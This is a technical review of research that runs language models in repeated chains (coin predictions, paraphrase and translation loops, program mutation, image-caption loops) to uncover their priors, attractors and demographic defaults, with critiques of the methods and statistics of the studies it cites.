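| Model | Same end from every seed? | Where the chains ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | no | all heads or all tails, in the proportions that copying predicts |
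| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | spread around an even split |
| Claude 3 Haiku | yes | spread around an even split |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | mostly towards few heads |
| GPT-4o | yes | nearly always all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | nearly always all tails |

GPT-4o mini closely fits the copying account. A model can put almost all its probability on one number, so even at a temperature of 1 its answers may not vary as samples from a posterior would. The two Claude models, however, gave roughly what most people would expect for coins. GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the original experiment, was not among the six models, so copying is a likely but undemonstrated explanation of its U shape.

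Reaching the same end from every seed isn't enough to show that a chain has recovered a model's prior. GPT-4o's chains always ended at all heads, which would pass that test, but Cui and Yu attribute this result to the procedure. GPT-4o avoided predicting 0 heads, even after ten tails in a row, and otherwise seems to have mostly copied the proportion it saw. If it predicted 5 heads in 100 after ten tails, the next ten flips would contain at least one head 40% of the time, so the chain would soon move away from all tails. GPT-4o did not similarly avoid predicting all heads, so chains that reached all heads stayed there.

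GPT-4o does tend to avoid predicting zero, and Cui and Yu are willing to call this a prior of sorts. But this small quirk in the answer to one question determined the whole result, and it is very different from a belief that coins always land heads.

A failed seed test also needs care, because a slow chain can depend on its seed for a while even if the model samples perfectly. If a Bayesian with a uniform prior over coins sees ten flips at a time, each step keeps 10/12 of the average distance from an even split. After 12 steps, about 11% of the seed's effect is left. GPT-4o mini's results are convincing because they matched the specific split that copying predicts for each start.

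### Why the lifespan task passed

All six models settled on much the same lifespans from every seed. If a model always chose the lifespan that made the given age most likely, it would copy the age. It would answer 51 for a man met at 51, since a longer life spreads the chance over more years, and so predict that every man was about to die. None of the models did this, and Cui and Yu conclude that they made random draws in this task.

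That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. A model that answered 78 for every man younger than 78 would also give the same result from every reasonable seed, without any sampling. The chain would show a single spike at 78 and would not reflect the model's knowledge of how much lifespans vary. Whether or not the model samples, the seed quickly stops affecting the results of the lifespan task because the tester draws a fresh age each time. A more direct check is to ask about a 51-year-old several hundred times and see whether the answers are as spread out as the posterior should be.

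Other studies have tested both halves of the assumption that models update their beliefs like Bayesians and then sample answers from them. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) supports the first half. The models it tested often began with biased expectations about coins but broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips. The evidence on sampling is less favorable. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models and found that they fail to turn their internal estimates of probability into matching random outputs. The strongest models could do so when the prompt supplied random numbers to work from. A model may therefore hold a sensible posterior and still break the chain because it doesn't sample its answers from that posterior.

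### Dates for superhuman AI and a Mars colony

Zhu and Griffiths also used chains for events whose dates GPT-4 would give only vaguely, if at all, when asked directly. Each prompt supplied the date of an earlier milestone and asked for the date of a later event. One prompt asked when artificial intelligence might surpass human capabilities in all areas if it reached human level by a certain year. The other two asked for the date of zero carbon emissions given the date of fully renewable energy, and the date of a Mars colony given the date of a Moon colony. The seed was the year 2200. After each answer, they drew the next milestone date at random between 2024 and the year the model had just given.

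The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. They describe GPT-4 Turbo, whose training text ended in December 2023, and are not independent evidence of when these events will happen.

They may not even show what the model expected. Suppose it had no view about dates and simply added ten years to whatever year the prompt contained. On average, each random draw halves the distance between the last answer and 2024, and the model then adds ten. The average answer m, counted in years after 2024, settles where

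m = m/2 + 10

so m = 20, which is 2044. The median comes out at about 2043, one year away from the published figure for superhuman AI. An added gap of 11 years would give 2045, and one of 14 years would give 2050.

This rule involves no sampling and no prior over dates, but it would pass the seed test, since the year 2200 has almost no influence after 12 steps. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 followed the rule, but the published medians are consistent with it, and "about a decade later" is a plausible answer to a question in this form. Changing the earliest allowed year from 2024 to 2034 would be a good test. Under the rule, all the answers would move ten years later, whereas they should move much less if the model has a firm expectation about dates.

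### Chains that settle without a prior

The theorem assumes a prior and shows that a chain will converge to it, but a chain can also converge when there is no prior. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, consider chains in which the model redraws one detail of an object at a time, such as a cat's age or breed, given the other details. If the model gives every option at least some probability, the chain has exactly one long-run distribution, even if the model's answers contradict each other and fit no prior. Choi and colleagues describe this distribution as a compromise between the model's answers. So for chains of this kind, even perfect agreement between seeds doesn't show that there was a prior to recover.

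The compromise can still be useful. Choi and colleagues gave models sets of 64 true-or-false claims and redrew each answer in light of the others. On claimed solutions to school mathematics problems, the small model Llama 3.1 8B judged 89% correctly this way, up from 79% when it went through the claims once in random order. OLMo 3 32B rose from 80% to 87%. Both were base models, which have not had the later training that makes models follow instructions. In a simpler task, drawing random numbers from a given distribution, instruction training introduced a bias that carried over into the chains.

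Different chains on the same model can also give different results, as they did for BERT. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths used two kinds of chain to find out which colours GPT-4 associates with six things, including chocolate, lemons and lavender (*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, 2024). Each colour was a set of three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. In one kind of chain, the tester hid one number and GPT-4 filled it in. In the other, GPT-4 chose between the current colour and a new one.

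They compared the results with people's colours on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Of all the methods they tried, the chain of choices came closest to people for four of the six things, and they judge it the best overall. But its distances ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, close to no overlap. The distances are high partly because 500 samples were sorted into 1,800 small bins, which makes even similar distributions look different. For lavender, the distance was 0.81 for the chain of choices and 0.97 for the filling-in chain. Since the two methods are meant to recover the same prior, at least one had either not settled or not recovered it.

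### Newer models

The broadest follow-up so far is *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), by Yan, Zhu and Zhu, one of whom also wrote the GPT-4 study. They ran chains on 20 models, including members of the GPT-5 family, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The chains used the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. Each model saw five past exchanges and predicted what fraction the next player would return. The tester then used that fraction to simulate five new exchanges.

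The design improves on the original in several ways. It used nine seeds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and ran 30 chains of 30 steps from each. All the models settled, usually within 20 steps, by a standard measure that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. GPT-4.1's results were the closest to those of human players, who return 37% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that people would return less than that.

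Yan and colleagues also repeated the prediction test, for GPT-4.1 only. This time the new task differed more from the chains, because the model had to play the second player and decide how much to return. The recovered prior had an error of 0.119, against 0.161 for a uniform prior. That is better evidence than the gene experiment provided. But a prior taken from human players did almost as well, at 0.127. Much of the gain may therefore come from rough information about how people play, which many priors would include.

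The theorem requires each answer to be a random draw from the model's posterior, but the prompts asked for a prediction, which Yan and colleagues treat as the posterior average. If a model's prior exactly matched the human return rates, which have a standard deviation of 0.114, and it always answered with its posterior average, the chain would settle on a standard deviation of about 0.08. The chain would pass every check on seeds but make the model look more certain than it is. How close a model comes to this depends on how much its answers vary when it is given the same exchanges twice.

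The recovered prior also depended on the description of the players. When Yan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 who the first player was, the average return under the recovered prior ranged from 30% to 45% across descriptions. Ratings of how warm and competent that person seemed predicted most of the variation.

The evidence is thin for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The GPT-5 family includes such models, but they were told to answer rapidly and give only the answer, and the paper does not state how much reasoning they did. No published study appears to run the same chain with reasoning on and off. Reasoning could well make the method less effective, because a model that reasons about ten coin flips may calculate the proportion or the posterior average and then give that value every time.

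When Choi and colleagues asked models to accept or reject numbers by placing bets, a larger model that wrote out its reasoning tried to calculate the correct odds. This partly corrected the bets, because the method needed a calculated threshold. In a chain that needs random draws, calculating the answer would instead produce a narrow or false prior.

One way around the sampling problem is to skip the chain and read the model's probabilities directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, take the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed set of answers and convert them to log-odds. They then treat each result as a sum:

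observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence in the prompt + noise

With enough prompts, the prior term they all share can be estimated. This method treats the prior as a summary of the model's preferences and does not assume that the model really reasons by Bayes' rule.

In a test of the method, small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models received random strings of letters and had to say how far someone had shifted each letter along the alphabet to encode them. Random strings contain no message, so the evidence term is the same for every answer and drops out of the calculation. Each model still clearly favoured some of the 26 possible shifts, and the favoured shifts differed between models. For an ordinary prompt about a nurse or an engineer, the tester has to specify how strongly the wording points to each answer before calculating a prior. The same unknown makes a single round trip hard to interpret.

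## What do long paraphrase and translation chains settle on?

Repeated paraphrase breaks several conditions of the convergence theorem, so the final text may not reflect the model's prior. The chains still tend to settle, and they reveal defaults that tests of gender miss, such as particular wordings, a friendlier tone or a standard way of structuring a program.

### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

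Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 steps. The 450 seeds were opening sentences from collections of books, film scripts and BBC news. In one example, two small models always picked the likeliest word. The seed was "We begin with a prologue", and every later version kept the last three words, so the table shows only how each sentence opened:

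| Step | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | We begin | We begin |
| 1 | We start | The story commences |
| 2 | We begin | The narrative begins |
| 3 | We start | The story commences |
| 4 | We begin | The narrative begins |

Qwen's chain cycles between the seed and one other sentence. Llama's chain also ends in a cycle of two sentences, but it never returns to the seed. A sentence that a model returns unchanged is a fixed point, or a cycle of length one. A cycle of any length is an attractor if chains from different seeds move towards it. Llama's cycle would be an attractor if a chain from another seed, such as "The film opens with a prologue", also ended there, but a single chain can't show this.

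When a model always picks the most likely word, each sentence has exactly one successor. There are only so many sentences of a given length, so every chain must eventually return to an earlier sentence and repeat from there. We therefore learn little from the repetition itself. If each of N possible sentences were assigned a random successor, a chain would take about √(πN/2) steps on average to repeat, or about 1,250 steps for a million sentences. The models typically needed only a few steps, so they use a much narrower range of rewordings than the language allows.

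### Why paraphrase alternates between two versions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found similar cycles in eight models. Each model paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In every round it produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input. To measure the alternation, they compared each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier:

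τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that never changed would also score 1, so a high τ doesn't show whether the text has reached a cycle or a fixed point. But when Wang and colleagues compared all the rounds with each other, the even-numbered rounds resembled each other, and so did the odd-numbered ones.

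One of their chains began with a paragraph praising Australia and its tradition of "an honest days pay for an honest days work". The first paraphrase turned this into "fair compensation for hard work", and later ones alternated between "fair compensation" and "fair pay". The original's "spectacular" landscapes became "stunning" in odd rounds and "breathtaking" in even ones. The claims also weakened. By the seventh round, "the best country in the world" had become "one of the most remarkable places on Earth".

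The cycle probably has two versions because the model is instructed to paraphrase, and a paraphrase has to differ from its input. A model given its most likely version must write its second most likely, and it can return to the first in the next round. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for a text that differed from both, the cycle grew to three versions.

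They report an even higher score, 0.87, for a chain that translates between English and Chinese. But in that chain, the text from two steps earlier is in the same language by design, so the alternation is expected. The score shows only that a round trip changed the text fairly little.

A chain can reach a fixed point, a text that the model returns unchanged, if the instruction doesn't demand a change. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, to improve the writing but keep the content. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a fixed point, after 2.6 rounds on average. The first revision altered only about 6% of the text, so the fixed points probably stayed close to the 50 different originals. They show what GPT-5.5 leaves unchanged, which may be quite different from what it would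 write from scratch.

At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 56% did so in the last round. So one unchanged round is poor evidence that a chain has stopped changing.

Some fixed points have more mundane causes. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) describes chains in which a model repeatedly looks for bugs in a program and fixes them. Some chains stopped because the model reported no bugs, and others because the passage it tried to replace did not exist in the code. Other chains cycled, some of them between a correct program and an incorrect one.

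### When do chains keep producing new sentences?

Exact repeats depend heavily on always picking the likeliest word. When Geng and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini sample at a temperature of 0.7, its chains were much more varied, and many were still producing new sentences after 500 steps:

| | Film scripts | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentences in the first 50 steps | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Different sentences in all 500 steps | 104 | 106 | 163 |
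| Chains with at most three different sentences in the last 50 steps | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Chains with a brand-new sentence in the last 50 steps | 67% | 66% | 76% |

New sentences did become less frequent. About half the sentences were new in the first 50 steps, but only about one in every three to six after that. Geng and colleagues estimate that the chains spent between 62% and 74% of their time on roughly ten sentences each. A typical chain thus keeps returning to a small set of sentences, with brief departures in between.

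Even 500 steps were too few to show how often each sentence would appear in the long run. Geng and colleagues estimated these frequencies from the first half of each chain, and their estimates predicted the second half slightly worse than a plain count of the first half did. A tester who counts the outputs of a 50-step chain is probably measuring only the chain's early behavior.

These results are compatible with the two-version cycles, because Wang and colleagues measured similarity and Geng and colleagues counted exact matches. A chain can alternate between two forms and still change a synonym or a comma each time. Wang and colleagues also strengthened their cycles by always passing on the most probable of the ten candidates. The cycles weakened when they picked a candidate at random.

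Longer seeds usually led to more variety, though how much depended on the material. For GPT-4o-mini with sampling, the correlation between seed length and the number of different sentences was 0.64 for books but only 0.23 for film scripts. Whole paragraphs rarely came back word for word, even when single sentences within them did.

### Tone, difficulty and length

A chain may never repeat a sentence and still drift in a consistent direction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, therefore tracked four properties of the text instead of its exact wording:

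- **Toxicity** is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful.
- **Positivity** runs from −1 to 1 and comes from ratings of the emotional tone of words.
- **Difficulty** combines sentence length with the share of long words, and roughly gives the years of schooling a reader needs.
- **Length** is the number of characters.

One experiment used six models and 20 starting texts taken from scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. In each chain, a model repeatedly did one of three tasks: rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. The experiment ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, starting text and task, for a total of 1,800 chains.

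For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

If each further 50 steps had the same effect, and s were between −1 and 1, the value would approach I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this limit the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. For example, if the values for difficulty were I = 6 and s = 0.4, the position would be 6 / 0.6 = 10 and the strength would be 0.6. A text that starts at a difficulty of 20 would reach 14 after 50 steps and 11.6 after 100, and would keep approaching 10.

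The method found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but its criterion is easy to meet. It requires only a slope between −1 and 1, which regression to the mean can produce because the seeds included texts chosen for extreme scores. An attractor's strength measures how far the seed's influence has faded, not how similar the final texts are to each other, so a model that ignored its input and wrote about random subjects would score close to 1.

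A single line can also hide two separate groups of texts. For both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, the final positivity scores had two peaks. If half the final texts scored −0.8 and half scored 0.8, regardless of the seed, the method would report an attractor at 0, even though no text scored 0.

The clearest result was for toxicity, which quickly fell almost to zero and had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Positivity changed little when models rephrased a text, but rose when they continued it or took inspiration from it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B tended to lengthen them.

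One seed text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 successive rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it had become a calm note about ending a friendship, although the original message denied that the two were friends. When the model was asked to take inspiration from the previous text at each step, the chain ended with advice on empathy and authentic relationships. When it was asked to continue the text, the chain ended with a eulogy for a dear friend.

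A model's first output can be a poor predictor of its later ones. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Mistral's continuations could also break down suddenly. In one chain, the hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step, and the text later shrank to hashtags and brief descriptions.

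Perez and colleagues also compared two models with their base versions. The instruction-trained versions settled on shorter but more difficult texts. Toxicity settled at about the same level with or without instruction training, so the training alone doesn't explain the polite endings. Because most ordinary text isn't toxic, a chain that drifts towards ordinary text will become more polite.

### Which facts survive repeated translation?

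Geng and three others from the same team had already studied translation chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) sent 450 English documents of 100 to 200 words through 100 round trips with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each chain used French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai. To measure the loss of facts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each result into small claims and check them against the original.

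In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten trips through Thai, Llama's version said that a bus had received a $50,000 fine over a large rock. After 100 trips, it said that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion. The number stayed the same, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. The change from pounds to dollars may reflect a default, though one example can't establish that.

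French, German and Dutch preserved facts best, and Thai worst. The table gives the average slope of the factual score for the news articles, where a more negative figure means faster loss:

| Intermediate language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
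| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These slopes are useful for ranking, but they can't be the loss per round trip, because a hundred losses of 0.038 would add up to 3.8 and the score only runs from 0 to 1.

Mohamed and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to script and partly to the models having seen less text in some languages. The second explanation fits better, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet but did worse than Chinese with Mistral. It also means that the lost facts partly reflect weak translation rather than what a model assumes by default.

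Longer routes did far more damage. When each trip passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with the two models mixed, the factual score was about 5% after ten trips and 4% after 100. The score levelled off because there was little left to lose. This isn't evidence of an attractor, since the study compared each text only with its own original. Two documents could each lose 96% of their facts and end up with nothing in common.

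### Programs that keep their structure

Code makes it easier to separate structure from surface detail. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models repeatedly alter small programs that steer an agent around a grid. The researchers accepted every valid change, regardless of how well the resulting program worked. They counted the different programs in each chain and the different "skeletons", which keep a program's loops, conditions and nesting but replace details such as "turn left" with placeholders.

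In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran 150 chains of 300 steps, one for each combination of 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. The median chain visited only about ten program structures, or skeletons. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20, so more than 93% of the changes in those chains led back to a skeleton already used. A traditional method that replaces random parts of a program visited about 143 skeletons over the same number of steps.

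The wording of the instruction made an enormous difference. Gurkan and colleagues reran four of the instructions 30 times each from the same starting program:

| Instruction | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
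| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Gurkan and colleagues' conclusion that models have a built-in bias towards a few structures. Three of the four instructions ask for small changes, so a model that keeps the same skeleton is following them. The instruction that asks for exploration produced about as much variety as the random method. A chain with 1.7 skeletons may also have stayed near its starting program rather than being drawn to a structure from elsewhere. Showing an attractor would require chains from different programs to reach the same skeletons, and counting the skeletons within each chain can't show whether they do.

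How widely a chain explores also depends on the model. Across seven models given the same four instructions, those that explored widely under one instruction generally did so under the others. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so the exact figures are uncertain.

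### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature makes chains more varied, as in Geng and colleagues' sampled sentences, but Perez and colleagues found that it also strengthened attractors when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them. Randomness could explain both of these seemingly conflicting effects if it helps a chain move away from its starting text. A chain that always takes the most likely word can get caught in a cycle close to that text, whereas sampling leads it through more texts and makes its final output depend less on the first.

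The translation chains fit this account. When Llama repeatedly translated text into French and back at a temperature near zero, it lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it lost the most facts and kept losing them. A low temperature is therefore better for preserving a document, but finding an attractor that doesn't depend on the seed requires sampling.

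Wang and colleagues still saw the alternation between two versions when they increased randomness by raising the temperature to 1.5, and higher temperatures produced nonsense.

### Does the attractor belong to the model or the prompt?

Changing the instruction can stop a chain from settling. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) found that texts moved closer together in meaning when they were repeatedly paraphrased, but kept moving apart when the instruction was to negate them.

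*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tests more directly how instructions affect a chain. The paper audits simulations in which language models stand in for groups of people, and reruns several of them. One was a telephone game by Liu and colleagues, in which 15 model-driven agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The rerun used three conditions: the original instruction, no instruction about accuracy, and an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible.

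Messages lost their similarity to the original significantly faster when the prompt didn't ask for accuracy. The difference between leaving out that request and asking for inaccuracy was not significant (p = 0.079). The paper concludes that the accuracy in the original study came from the prompt and that models naturally tend to distort.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second goes too far. The estimated difference between no instruction and deliberate inaccuracy was 0.044 (95% interval about −0.005 to 0.093). The difference between the accurate condition and no instruction was significant, but it was only 0.011. If both figures are on the same scale, the data are consistent with a gap between no instruction and inaccuracy several times larger than the one the paper treats as important. The lack of significance mostly reflects an imprecise estimate.

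Removing one instruction also doesn't separate the model's own tendencies from the effects of the prompt. The agents still had to pass on a message in their own words, and that task allows some changes and discourages others. Every chain needs a prompt, so a tester can only find out which results stay the same across prompts.

The experiment measured how far messages moved from the original, but not what they turned into. If all three conditions led to the same kind of message at different speeds, that would point to the model as the cause, whereas different kinds of messages would mean the prompt was at least partly responsible.

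In the telephone-game chains of Perez and colleagues, toxicity fell close to zero whether the models rephrased, took inspiration from or continued the text, so its final level does not depend much on the prompt. The level at which positivity settled did depend on the task. In a further test, Llama 3 8B was told to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", and greater freedom strengthened the attractors for every property except length. Rewording an instruction without changing how much freedom it gave made little difference.

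### Is an attractor a default?

A default fills a gap in the input, but each step of a paraphrase chain gives the model a complete text. The easiest response is often to keep most of it. A text can therefore last through the chain because the model readily copies it, even if the model would rarely write it unprompted.

Suppose a model has two ways of putting something, A and B, and writes A 90% of the time when it starts from scratch. In a chain, it changes A to B in 5% of steps, but changes B to A in only 1%, perhaps because B is a stock phrase that it leaves alone. In the long run, the share of B is

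0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

The chain would settle mainly on B, although the default is A. Starting from different seeds wouldn't expose the mistake, since every chain would eventually reach the same 83%. In the extreme case, a program that copied its input would make every text a fixed point without favoring any of them.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the attractors reflect what is probable under the models. As their chains went on, each text became easier to predict from the one before. When they alternated between four models, the cycles persisted, and the other models' paraphrases also became increasingly predictable to Llama 3 8B. The researchers take this as a sign that several models tend toward the same wording.

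But these are probabilities of a text given a very similar text. Once a chain only swaps synonyms, almost any model will assign the next version a high probability, because most of its wording is already in the previous one. The relevant figure would be the probability of the final wording without an earlier version in the prompt. One way to estimate it is to give the model a bare list of the paragraph's facts, have it write the paragraph several hundred times, and count how often "fair compensation" and "stunning landscapes" appear.

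Another check is to disturb the chain. Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms barely weakened the cycle, lowering its score from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses controlled changes of this kind to measure how firmly a chain stays in the region where it has settled. A chain that returns after a large change is doing more than copying, though it may be returning to a wording specific to the prompt.

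A model's output is most likely to reflect its defaults when the task leaves little to copy. GPT-3.5 turned an angry message into advice on empathy when asked to write something new, so it had to supply the subject and tone itself. The weaker claims about Australia are less certain evidence of a default, because the model may have softened them once and then preserved the change.

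## What changes when images are turned into words and back?

A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. It may mention that someone is dancing but not the dancer's age, sex or ethnicity, so an image generator working from the caption has to draw a particular person without those details. A writer can avoid giving a gender by using "they", but there are few ways to do so in a picture of a face. One is to draw a silhouette, as a generator sometimes did when the caption described a sad person.

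How much a caption leaves out depends on the instructions. A model told to describe every detail will probably mention a beard or a headscarf. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) told their model to describe only a person's activity or emotion, in 50 to 60 words. Most captions used neutral words such as "person" or "they", even for people who looked clearly male or female, and few mentioned age or ethnicity.

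A caption that leaves out the explicit words can still contain other cues. In *Recursion, Regurgitation, and Regeneration*, Donnell-Lonon (2026) ran image loops on pictures of well-known people with GPT-4o and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Even when a caption didn't name the person, the rest of the description could still identify them well enough for the generator to draw the same person. When the description wasn't enough, the generator drew someone similar.

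### One loop per photograph

Dogan and colleagues used two sets of photographs. PHASE has everyday scenes from the web, labeled for activity and emotion, and RAF-DB has close-up faces, labeled for emotion. The open model LLaVA wrote a caption for each photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new image from the caption.

The team ran only one loop per photograph because, in trials, further loops had changed little by a standard measure of similarity. That measure covers the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in it had also stopped changing.

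| Photographs | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music (PHASE) | women | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Dance and music (PHASE) | younger people | 33.1% | 85.8% |
| Sports (PHASE) | women | 9.3% | 19.9% |
| Happy (PHASE) | women | 50.4% | 77.2% |
| Happy (PHASE) | younger people | 20.0% | 65.1% |
| Happy (RAF-DB) | women | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Happy (RAF-DB) | Asian people | 16.4% | 0.65% |
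| Happy (RAF-DB) | Black people | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Sad (RAF-DB) | Asian people | 18.1% | 0.37% |
| Surprised (RAF-DB) | White people | 86.0% | 98.2% |

The shares of women for sports and for happy people in PHASE come from the study's image counts. In its text, the study reports the same rise, from 59.1% to 92.0%, for both sets of happy people, but the PHASE counts don't match those figures, which probably apply only to RAF-DB.

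For every emotion in RAF-DB, the images shifted towards women and younger people. Skin tone in PHASE changed much less, and in different directions. People shown at work became lighter-skinned on average, while dancers and musicians became darker-skinned.

The final share of women in the generated images is better evidence of a default than the direction of the shift, which depends on the share in the original photographs. Dogan and colleagues point out that the share of women rose in the sports images, against the stereotype that links sport with men. But only 9% of the people in the original sports photographs were women, so a generator that drew women in 20% of its sports images would raise the share and still draw four men for every woman. In PHASE, the final shares are 20% for sports, 57% for anger, 66% for dance and music, and 77% for happiness, an order that fits the stereotype fairly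 well.

### How much gender survives in a caption?

If the captions carried no information about gender, men and women in the original photographs would be equally likely to come back as women. Dogan and colleagues don't report these two rates, but they can be worked out from the shares in the table and Cohen's kappa, which measures how often an image kept its label beyond what chance would produce. The results are approximate:

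| | Women who came back as women | Men who came back as women |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 56% | 16% |
| Dance and music | 85% | 61% |

So the captions did carry information about gender, perhaps through clothing, the kind of sport or an occasional "he" or "she". Both columns combine the generator's defaults with evidence from the captions, and its response to a caption with no gender cue probably lies somewhere between them. For dance and music, most images of men came back as images of women despite whatever evidence remained.

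These rates also give a rough idea of what more loops would do. If every loop had the same effect, the share of women in the sports images would settle at

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.44) ≈ 27%

and the share in the dance and music images at about 80%. A single loop would then understate where the chain was heading. The calculation assumes that LLaVA describes generated images as it describes photographs, which nobody has checked here.

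### Who labelled the images?

The "before" and "after" figures come from different labellers. For the originals, Dogan and colleagues used the labels that came with each set. The PHASE labels, described in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), came from three crowd workers who judged each person. There were too many new images to label by hand, so Dogan and colleagues had LLaVA choose from a short list of options. LLaVA had also written the captions, and they don't report testing its labelling on the original photographs.

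A difference between labellers could therefore look like a change in the people, but only an enormous difference would explain the largest shifts. For dance and music, LLaVA would have to mistake 56% of the men for women, although the crowd workers found gender easy to judge and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.89). For the happy faces in RAF-DB, it would have to fail to label 96% of the Asian people as Asian. The sports result is less secure, since mistaking about 12% of the men for women would explain the whole shift.

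The age results for PHASE are the weakest. The crowd workers agreed only moderately about age (0.44), and the two labellers may have used different age groups. In PHASE, young adults are 15 to 29 and adults are 30 to 64. The only labelling prompt in the study uses RAF-DB's groups, which include 20 to 39 and 40 to 69. If the team also used that prompt for PHASE and treated the 20-to-39 group as young adults, everyone in their thirties would seem to have become younger even if the images hadn't changed.

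Having LLaVA label the original photographs too would settle most of this. People could then check a few hundred of the new images to see whether LLaVA makes different mistakes on generated faces.

When shown the original happy faces from RAF-DB, LLaVA chose the right emotion for 83% of the men and 85% of the women, but after the loop it did so for only 47% and 53%. Either the new faces no longer looked happy or LLaVA was bad at reading them. The second possibility would be a further reason to doubt its demographic labels. For sports images, however, its accuracy rose from 71% to 84% for men and from 67% to 76% for women, perhaps because the generator replaced unusual photographs with more typical ones.

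### Why would a generator draw more women?

Dogan and colleagues suspect that LLaVA relies on irrelevant parts of the image, such as hair. They measured how much the face, hair, body and background each contributed when LLaVA named an emotion or activity. For happiness in PHASE, the face contributed 23%, hair 22%, the body 27% and the background 28%. An uninformative measurement would give 25% each, so these figures are little evidence of reliance on hair. They also describe how LLaVA reads an image, not how Stable Diffusion chooses a gender when the caption gives none.

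Another possible cause is how image generators are tuned. Developers use reward models, which score how good an image is, to improve a generator's output. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that adjusting images to raise these scores can change the apparent race and gender of the people in them, even when the prompt mentions neither. The paper used the same automatic classifier before and after the adjustment, so a change of labeller can't explain the result, but the classifier's mistakes could still affect it. The generators it tested did not include Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the link to the Cambridge results is a guess.

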